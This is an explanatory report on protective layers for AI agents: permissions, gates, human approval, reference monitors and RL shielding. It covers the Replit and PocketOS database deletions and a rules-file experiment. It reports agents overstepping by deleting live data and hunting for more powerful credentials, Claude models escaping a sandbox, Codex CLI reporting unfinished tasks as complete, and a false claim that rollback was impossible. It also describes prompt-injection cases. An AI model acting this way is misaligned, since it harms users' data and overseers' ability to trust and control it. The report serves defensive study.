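# Protective layers around AI systems: preventing naive mistakes without losing usefulness

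## What a protective layer is and which mistakes it is meant to stop

A protective layer is anything outside an AI model that limits what the model's outputs or actions can do, without changing the model itself. Examples include a filter that checks a chatbot's answers before customers see them and a database account that lets a program read records but not delete them. Programmers have restricted ordinary software in this way for decades. Such restrictions have become more important for AI as companies connect models to email, files and payment systems, where a wrong output can delete a file or send money as well as mislead a reader.

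An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as running commands or sending email, as well as producing text. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model cannot act on a file directly. Instead, it writes a request, called a tool call, that names a tool and gives the details (delete this folder, send this message), and ordinary software carries it out. Most protective layers act after the model writes the request and before the software carries it out. A gate is a component that allows, blocks or replaces the proposed action at that point. Agents string many tool calls together, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minor error early in the sequence can cascade into a high-impact action later.

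### Why a helpful agent does damage

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to renumber pages, and it deleted the files. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), he recovered them only because Dropbox keeps old versions that Claude could not access. This was a naive mistake, meaning a harmful action without harmful intent that a competent person who knew the situation would have avoided.

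Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 article about the company's programming agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and goals of its own.

An overeager agent has the user's goal right but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of authorisation, separate from lack of skill. They count an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as the folder that holds login keys.

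In one simple example, an AI agent is asked to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one, named .env.old, looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted it. Those runs could still have passed a test of coding ability, because the rubbish was gone.

Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios of this sort, for a total of about 7,500 runs. Three products with permissive default settings overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model inside. A fourth, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the software around it, which is good evidence that a model's surroundings matter as well as its training. These rates don't show how often agents overstep in daily use, because the researchers kept only scenarios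 with traps that a reckless agent would fall into and a cautious one would avoid. *SNARE* (2026), a related test whose scenarios are also built to provoke overstepping, reports it in about one in five harmless tasks overall.

In an honest error, the agent acts on a false belief, such as that a shared resource is a private test copy. Cross describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code had explicit instructions to modify only a test copy of a project. The folders contained a Windows directory junction, an entry that looks like a folder but leads to a different one. The agent misread where the copy ended and deleted roughly 48,000 real files in 103 seconds.

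Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose a company's sensitive data without anyone clicking on anything. The sender of such an email intends harm, but the agent's mistake is still naive.

The remaining case is an agent with goals of its own, which researchers call a misaligned model. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. But misalignment is not always easy to distinguish from overeagerness. Two months later, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that, to finish their assigned task, Claude models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The rest of this report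 mainly covers overeagerness, honest error and prompt injection, and takes up misaligned goals when discussing more capable systems.

### Separating ability from permission

Protective layers are designed to separate what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. A model may be able to write the command that erases a database, but if its account has no right to run that command, writing it does no damage, and the model can still use all its other abilities. Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter the sandbox, so nothing inside can leak them, whether through a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected workaround or an attacker.

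A protective layer lets people rely on a small, simple component instead of a large, opaque one. A programmer can read and test twenty lines of code that block deletions outside a named directory, whereas nobody can establish that a language model will never delete the wrong folder by reading the billions of numbers inside it.

In computer security, such a component is called a reference monitor. It must meet three criteria that go back to James Anderson in the early 1970s: no action can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is simple enough to verify. *Kairos* (2026) applies the idea to agents by treating the model, its tools and its memory as one untrusted unit. Every effect on the outside world has to pass through a few fixed channels, and none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it. The guarantee holds only if, among other things, there are no other channels and the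 monitor is correct.

The requirement that nothing can bypass the monitor is easy to get wrong. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used programming agents and found access checks inside individual tools. The file tool refused to write to a protected file, but the same write then succeeded through the command line.

Engineers of physical systems developed a similar arrangement. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes designs in which an unverified advanced controller runs the system while a trusted monitor checks the safety limits. If the system can no longer stay within those limits, a simpler controller with better safety assurance takes over. The later cases include two devices of this kind. A shield is a gate computed from a formal model of the environment so that the agent can never be forced into an unsafe state. A fallback hands a blocked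 request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

### Why not train the model to behave?

Developers train their models to follow human intentions and values, an aim the field calls alignment. This training reduces naive mistakes. But a model's outputs are probabilistic, and according to Anthropic, model-level defences only influence what an agent tends to do and don't limit what it could do.

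Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that hard limits, which they call capability control, should be a separate goal from alignment. They reason that alignment depends on context, because the same answer can be proper in a classroom and harmful elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit applies whatever reason the user gives, so it would always rule out detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. Developers can impose limits through the training data, changes to the model's internals, or controls on the finished system. Only controls on the finished system are protective layers in the sense used here. Siddiqui and colleagues consider them a primary line of defence for agents, since some of them can give firm guarantees where training cannot. They want developers to use all three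 methods because each can fail in a different way.

Even a fully aligned model can make naive mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder because it confused two folders. This is a better reply to the objection that such a model would keep to the limits anyway than the one Siddiqui and colleagues give. They argue that a backstop is still necessary because alignment depends on context, which leaves it open to manipulation. That is convincing about present models, but less so about the perfect one in the objection.

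They also conjecture that the hard limits cause most of the performance loss from safety training, and that alignment itself causes little. As evidence, they point out that models refuse harmless requests, a known side effect of safety training. This remains a conjecture because developers usually train for both at once, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

An absolute ban suits recipes for deadlier pathogens, because hardly anyone is worse off without them. But deleting a folder can be routine or ruinous depending on the context, and an agent that could never delete anything would be useless for tidying up files. Most naive mistakes involve actions like this, so the layers around agents include much more than absolute bans.

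### Five kinds of layer

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) works through the case of a purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts orders for a company. The case can illustrate all five if extended slightly.

Written instructions are text that tells the model what to do, such as "order only from approved vendors." They are the weakest kind of layer and barely count as one, because they work only if the model complies. Li and colleagues find that rules in a prompt meet none of the three criteria for a reference monitor. Agents have deleted two companies' live databases despite such rules. Instructions do help, though. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it covered, but overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that passage. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic recommends written instructions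 for project conventions and enforced permissions for anything that must never happen.

A hard rule is a restriction that ordinary program code checks without any AI judgement. For example, the code blocks an order if the vendor's number is not on the approved list. Koch would reserve run-time checks for cases where the software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise and a mistake is hard to undo. He leaves "Treat suppliers fairly" to audits and human review because it is too vague for a run-time check.

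A judge is an AI model or trained classifier that decides whether a request or action is acceptable. For example, it might compare an order for 500 chairs with an employee's message asking for five. Judges can be wrong, but they can handle questions that no simple rule captures, such as whether "clean up old branches" gives an agent permission to delete the copies on a shared server.

Isolation with limited permissions removes an agent's means of doing harm before it acts. The purchasing agent gets login details only for the purchasing systems, so it can't access the payroll. Nobody has to decide anything when the agent acts. Koch notes that this also makes the other checks easier, since a list of approved vendors is simpler to enforce on an agent that has only purchasing tools.

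Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before the system takes it, as with purchases above EUR 5,000 in Koch's example. This adds knowledge that no program has, but only if the person is paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

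A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A gate misses 2 of the 10 harmful actions, a miss rate of 20%, and blocks 30 of the 990 harmless ones, a false-block rate of about 3%. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other does not matter.

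| Gate | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 100% | 0% |
| The gate in the example | 2 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 20% | 3% |
| Block everything | 0 of 10 | 990 of 990 | 0% | 100% |

A safety figure is therefore of little use without the false-block rate. Even a low false-block rate can be a nuisance when harmful actions are rare. Of the 38 actions the example gate stops, 30 are harmless.

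Whether the gate is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let H be the loss from each harmful action that gets through and B the loss from each harmless action that is blocked. The total loss is 10H if everything is allowed, 990B if everything is blocked, and 2H + 30B with the gate. The gate is therefore better than allowing everything when H is more than 3.75 times B, and better than blocking everything when H is less than 480 times B. If the worst outcome is a misnamed file that can be restored from a backup, it may be best to have no gate. A flat prohibition is better for an action that could destroy the company, because a gate that catches eight cases in ten would still let two through.

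### What usefulness costs

The false-block rate measures how often the layer blocks work it should have allowed. The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. The agent needs only one retry if it can find another route, but a night of work is lost if the whole job stops overnight.

Any check that runs while the agent works adds delay. Looking up a vendor in a list takes no noticeable time, starting a complete virtual machine (a simulated computer for the agent to work in) takes longer, and a human approver may not be available right away.

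Judges require extra compute because a second model has to process each action they review. Anthropic describes the extra compute as small for Claude Code. By contrast, Siddiqui and colleagues discuss methods that trace how each piece of input influenced an answer, and these can take more compute than producing the answer did.

Isolating an AI system removes some of its functions. When Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, it uses a container that disappears after the session. Little can go wrong there, but Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to files on the user's machine. Isolation caused a less expected problem in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Corporate customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that confined the agent.

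These drawbacks also create a safety problem, because users can often switch a layer off. Koch warns that people will bypass run-time controls that destroy usability.

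## Two deleted databases: rules the AI could read but nothing enforced

In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a programming agent deleted a company's live database despite written rules against unapproved or destructive changes. The rules were in the model's input, but none of the software that ran its commands enforced them.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Investor Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts, according to Fast Company's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. After about nine days, he told the agent to freeze the code. The rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." The agent then ran database commands without asking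 and erased the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The cause is less certain. Fortune reported that database queries had come back empty, but that detail comes from the agent's own answers when Lemkin questioned it. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. He complained that he had given an instruction eleven times in capital letters, but it is unclear which instruction he meant. An article on SaaStr's website connected the warnings with the freeze, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) puts the remark next to his complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

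The freeze was an instruction in a chat, not a setting in Replit. On 20 July Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze, and by his account the agent broke it again seconds later.

The agent could delete live records because Replit apps at the time used a single database for both testing and live data. Lemkin had assumed the two were separate. An agent needs permission to change test data, and here that permission also covered the live records.

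Afterwards the agent wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. But the rollback worked, and Lemkin had his data back by 19 July. Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The Stack also suggested that "production" overstated the status of a project Lemkin had built quickly to try out the product.

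Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change only the development database and reads live data through a read-only copy, so it can still investigate a fault using real records. The agent's changes can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies any changes to the development database's structure to the live one, and removing a column also removes the data in it. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval.

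The company also built a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss the code but not change it. SaaStr doubted that this was a true freeze.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking management software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume (roughly, a virtual hard disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

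To do this, it looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it allowed any action in his Railway account, including deletions. The agent sent a single volumeDelete command. Railway's software accepted the token and, without asking for confirmation, deleted the volume that held the live data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

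Two sets of written rules applied: Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules. The agent later quoted one rule that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for explicit requests. Read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion, because the agent deleted the volume without using Git, a program that tracks versions of code. But a competent programmer would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a live database.

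Accounts differ on the date of the deletion. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened "yesterday afternoon" and placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. That makes it Friday 24 April, the date in the AI Incident Database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives 27 April, which is probably when the news spread.

The OECD entry also records significant data loss, but Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Over the weekend, he had believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and he had restored the service from a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars whose bookings had vanished, and he spent Saturday helping rental companies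 rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the request had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard and that Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite. It does not specify which copy the engineers used. PocketOS apparently lost no data permanently, but it had an outage of about 30 hours and a weekend of emergency work.

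Newer models have made similar mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

### What the "confessions" are worth

Both agents wrote apologies that made headlines. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and, when Lemkin asked for a score, rated the severity of its actions 95 out of 100. The agent in Cursor listed the principles it had violated and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking.

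A language model generates an explanation like this as it does any other text, by continuing from the text in its context. After a deletion, that context includes the commands, the rules and usually an angry question. In his question, Lemkin had already accused the agent of acting "without permission during a code and action freeze," so a remorseful admission was a likely reply, whether or not it described the process that led to the command. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, the one thing Lemkin could easily check. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat details of the PocketOS case with caution because some came from the chatbot.

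Records from outside the model, such as the request that reached Railway and the token's permissions, are better evidence than the confession. They establish what happened, though not why. The model had probably received the rule it repeated in the confession, because according to Crane that rule matched Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules.

### What would have stopped the deletions

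Once each agent had sent its command, the written rule had no further effect, and the outcome depended on credentials, confirmation steps and backups.

At Replit, read-only access to live data would have been enough to limit the damage from the agent's mistake to test records.

A narrower token could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, depending on how it was narrowed. Crane complained that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that the steps for creating a token had made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. A token limited to staging could not have deleted a live volume. But this token was for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have allowed the deletion. It would be better to limit tokens by type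 of operation, as Crane also asks, so that a token for changing domains cannot delete storage.

A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it. Having to type the volume's name makes a distracted person pause, but an agent can type it too. Crane also suggests approval by text message or email. Because people seldom delete a live volume, such a message would probably get more attention than the routine prompts that Claude Code users nearly always approve. An automatic command reviewer, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, might also have caught the request.

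Another approach is to allow deletions but make them reversible. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but its API, the interface for programs, deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. The agent stays almost as useful, because it can still delete whatever its task requires. However, someone has to notice the mistake within 48 hours, and the delay doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as leaking a password.

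Backups offer similar protection, provided the credential that can delete the data can't also delete the backups. If one command can erase both, the backup doesn't protect the company against that command.

Enforced restrictions can fail too. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent then ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the code that was supposed to enforce its planning mode. Programmers can at least reproduce a bug like that, fix it and test the fix.

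### An experiment with a rules file

These incidents don't show how often written rules fail, because nobody reports the deletions a rule prevented. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to measure the effect directly.

Programmers often put a page of standing instructions in a project's main folder for agents to read. Dhuri, an independent researcher, wrote one of 278 words, with rules for tasks such as handling money and storing passwords. He tested it on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which he ran with a DeepSeek model. For comparison, he also ran the agents with no file and with a neutral file of about the same length. He published his predictions and analysis code before the run, and switched off the products' permission prompts to isolate the file's effect.

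In the main part, the agents completed programming tasks in up to 20 small projects, and Dhuri checked the results with tests the agents could not see. Automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across all the conditions. Without knowing which condition each came from, Dhuri judged all of them false alarms. The rules therefore had no bugs to prevent, but they did have a downside.

| Agent | Hidden tests passed, no file | Rules file | Neutral file |
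|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| All four | 98.2% | 90.9% | 97.0% |

Nearly all of the drop came from Codex CLI's response to one line in the file. The line required any operation that a caller might retry to be idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no additional effect. It also required the caller to send a key so that the software could recognise repeats. Another line limited the agents to what the task asked for, and a third called for the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI made the key mandatory for operations whose task descriptions had not mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed. Codex CLI's own tests passed, and in 11 of its 36 steps it reported the task complete when the software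 passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

Dhuri had not planned this conflict between the rules, and he accepts that Codex CLI's reading is defensible, though the hidden tests are based on his own. The 11 steps come from only four projects, in which later steps inherited the first failure, so they are weak evidence of how often Codex CLI would do this again. But they show that a written rule can reduce usefulness in a way its author did not foresee, since three agents read the same page differently from the fourth.

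The other part of the experiment tested three of the agents, without Gemini CLI, at four boundaries:

- The service refuses a request, but an older route marked "do not use" would complete the job.
- The agent's token does not work, and a more powerful token and a destructive administrator command are within reach, much as at PocketOS.
- Material that the agent has to read contains a planted instruction to send its token elsewhere.
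- A project file recommends an invented software package that the task does not need.

For these runs, Dhuri added a rule about the relevant boundary to the file. At the first three boundaries, he also placed a gate in front of the service. The gate was a simple filter with no AI that blocked and logged any request on a fixed list.

Agents tried to make forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. In one of the two runs with the rules file, the agent sent seven requests to a destructive route, including one with an administrator's token from a backup file. In its final message, the agent cited the rule that such a call needs a second person's confirmation.

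These numbers are too small to show whether the file made agents more careful. Each condition had only 15 runs at each boundary, so even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 20%. A mistake in Dhuri's script was a bigger problem. At the three boundaries with a gate, the script always kept the gate on for agents with the rules file and agents with no file, so he could not observe what the rules file would have achieved alone. Only agents with the neutral file ran there without a gate, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The package boundary had no gate, and no agent with the rules file or with no file added the package.

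The file may have had some influence. OpenCode used the more powerful token in all five of its runs at the second boundary without the file, but when the file was present, the gate blocked one attempt to use such a token and none reached the service. Qu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that written instructions help. They found that Claude Code stopped overstepping when the request spelled out its limits.

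It is easy to give an agent more access than intended, even in an experiment about access. Dhuri also accidentally left four companies' real API keys where every agent could read them. One run printed all four keys, but no agent misused them.

### Advice and barriers

Dhuri describes the rules file as advice, in contrast to the gate. His data alone cannot prove this distinction, but it follows from how the two work. Advice lowers the probability *p* that an agent attempts a harmful action. If an agent has *n* independent opportunities, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a good rule cuts *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 opportunities, the chance of at least one attempt is still 63%. That may be acceptable for a formatting mistake but not for the loss of a company's only database. A barrier such as the gate need not change *p*, because it determines what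 happens after the attempt.

However, advice can cover more than a barrier, which covers only what somebody has defined precisely enough for software to check. No filter can check an instruction like "verify before you act," and a model may sensibly extend a rule about git to databases. Developers can move many rules from the prompt into code, as later tests with customer-service assistants show, but they have to know which actions to restrict. Dhuri's gate worked because he had listed the forbidden requests in advance, and it would have let through an equally destructive request that was not on the list.

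## A learning agent that cannot choose an unsafe action: shielding

Shielding replaces a handwritten list of forbidden actions, like Dhuri's, with a calculation. The designer specifies what must never happen and how the environment can behave, and an algorithm works out which actions to forbid in each situation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed the method for agents that learn by trial and error.

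In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards those that earn the most reward. It often learns that an action is harmful only by taking it, which is acceptable in a video game but not in a car on a public road.

A shield must prevent every violation of the safety rule, both during and after training, and interfere only when an action could lead to a violation. Unlike a judge, a shield comes with a proof, but the proof holds only if the environment behaves as the designer described it.

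### How to build a shield

The designer first writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step", so G(level < 100) requires the level in a tank to stay below 100 at every step. The method works for rules that are broken at a definite moment, such as "the car never hits a wall". It doesn't cover "the car eventually arrives", because a car that hasn't arrived yet might still do so later.

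The designer also needs a simplified model of the environment. The model leaves out whatever is irrelevant to safety, including the rewards, and lists everything that could happen after each action. It may include events that never occur, which only makes the shield stricter than necessary, but it must not omit any that do.

An algorithm then turns the rule and the model into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state, and the environment can pick the worst outcome the model allows. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states. It then marks every state where the environment can force the system into a marked state whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, where the agent can stay safe for ever if it chooses well.

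The shield permits an action only if every outcome possible in the model keeps the system inside the winning region. Every state in that region has at least one such action, so the agent always has a permitted move. The shield has to look ahead because some accidents become unavoidable long before they happen, as when a car heading for a cliff is already too close to stop in time.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule in any environment that fits the model, and that it blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. Neither proof depends on how the agent chooses its actions, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands.

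### A water tank in numbers

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The tank must never run dry or fill up, so the level, measured in whole litres, has to stay between 1 and 99. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy, but it doesn't know in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

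Suppose the agent tries to open the valve when the level is *L* litres. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in and none flows out in each of the next three seconds, so the level rises by 6 litres. The shield can allow this only if *L* + 6 ≤ 99, so it must block opening the valve above 93 litres. If the agent tries to close the valve, the level falls by 1 litre a second for three seconds in the worst case. The shield can allow this only if *L* − 3 ≥ 1, so it must block closing the valve below 4 litres.

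The backward calculation gives the same limits. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is too much, because the level could reach 100. Each additional second the valve has to stay open lowers the limit by another 2 litres.

| Seconds the valve must keep its position | Too full for an open valve | Too empty for a closed valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 litres or more | 1 litre or less |
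| 2 | 96 litres or more | 2 litres or less |
| 3 (at the moment of switching) | 94 litres or more | 3 litres or less |

A gate that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, since the level could rise only to 99. The valve would then have to stay open, and the tank could overflow a second later.

The shield must force an open valve to close at 98 litres and a closed one to open at 1 litre. Opening the valve at 1 litre is soon enough, because at least as much water then flows in as out. Between 4 and 93 litres, an agent that has waited the required three seconds can either switch the valve or leave it as it is. The complete game has 602 states, which combine the water level with the valve's position and recent switches.

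### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with an already trained agent that cannot take such a list as input.

When the shield replaces an action, the designer can penalise the agent for the rejected action or credit that action with the reward that the replacement earned. With the second method, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because it is never penalised for them. Even penalties don't guarantee that it will stop, so Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training.

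Later tests show how much an agent can come to depend on its shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested agents on a two-player version of the game Snake (*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). A player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The shields blocked any move whose collision risk exceeded a set limit. The researchers trained agents in four ways, then had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

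| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Same, plus a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% limit, plus penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with a shield on, but with it off, the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best because it had learned from its own crashes. Penalizing agents for blocked moves during training reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. Switching off a shield after training may therefore leave a less safe agent than training without one.

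### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in a fixed order without hitting a wall. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two steps, and the other had a second robot to avoid. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Only unshielded robots ended with negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

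The second setting was a simulated car learning to drive clockwise around a block. The shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that collects divers. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any divers. With the shield, the agent broke neither rule, but its score was about the same as without it. In the water tank, agents with and without shields all learned the best way to run the valve, and the shielded ones did so considerably sooner.

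The agent learns faster partly because a blocked action can teach it several things at once. In the grid worlds, the robot could submit a ranking of up to three moves, and the shield carried out the first safe one. If all three were unsafe, the robot updated its estimates for those three and for the replacement. Fewer interruptions also help. A crash sent the car back to the start, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives fewer restarts as a reason for faster learning in Pac-Man.

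Penalties did not always help. In the grid with the second robot, only the agent that submitted three moves and received no penalties found the best route.

These results show that a shield need not make an agent less useful, but the conditions were favourable. The grid-world models were exact. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level from the game's internal state, whereas a shield on a real submarine would depend on a sensor.

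### When the model is wrong

If the water tank's pipe could deliver 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield would allow this because its proof covers only environments that fit the model. The original construction treats any event outside the model as a win for the agent, so the shield permits every action once it detects such an event.

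Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method. They argue that it is unavoidable, because if an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, the shield needs some information about when each action is unsafe. This is a fair argument, but the need for a model still limits where shielding can be used. A shield for the agent at PocketOS would have needed a model that recorded which storage volumes held live data and which tokens could delete them. Nobody involved seems to have had that information in one place.

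One alternative is to learn the model during training. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, record what happens after each sequence of actions and group situations that appear to develop in the same way. After one crash, the shield can block similar actions that the agent has never tried. It allows actions it has no information about, because the agent could not explore otherwise. The shield greatly reduced accidents during training, but some accidents have to happen before it can prevent others like them.

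*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restores a safety guarantee for learned models. Its shield accounts for uncertainty in the learned model and keeps the agent safe in the true environment with high confidence, including during training. The restrictions loosen as the model improves. This guarantee is weaker than the original one, under which the agent never acts unsafely, but the designer no longer needs to know exactly how the environment behaves.

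### When there are too many states

The tank's 602 states are easy to search. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in a model, so a complete search soon becomes impossible.

Leaving out irrelevant details makes a shield much easier to compute. In Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model has to record which dots are left, but the dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. By dropping them, Jansen and colleagues cut the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They also looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately. Even so, computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours.

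Könighofer and colleagues avoid most of this work by computing the shield during the game. A snake in a corridor has no decision to make until the next crossing, so the computer uses that time to examine only the situations that could arise soon. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in every measurement. In a first test with a simple learning agent, the shielded snake won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for the unshielded snake.

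This method saves time but gives a weaker guarantee. A move can look safe for 15 steps and still lead into a trap on the 16th. There is also no upper limit on how long a calculation might take, so the agent needs a safe way to wait. A warehouse robot can usually stop while it waits, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

### When some risk is unavoidable

The original shield treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a certain one. In the version of the water tank that Waga and colleagues use, the inflow is equally likely to be 1 or 2 litres a second, and the outflow 0 or 1. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank fills up only if the level rises by 2 litres three times in a row. The probability of that is (1/4)³, or about 1.6%, but the shield still blocks the action. In other environments every action carries some risk, so a shield that allows no risk can't be built.

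Jansen and colleagues therefore designed a shield that compares the risks of the available actions. For each action, it calculates the risk that would remain if the agent played as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if this risk is too high compared with the safest action's. A setting called δ controls how strict the shield is. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, at δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The researchers compared Pac-Man agents with and without the shield over 300 training games in each of four mazes.

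| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
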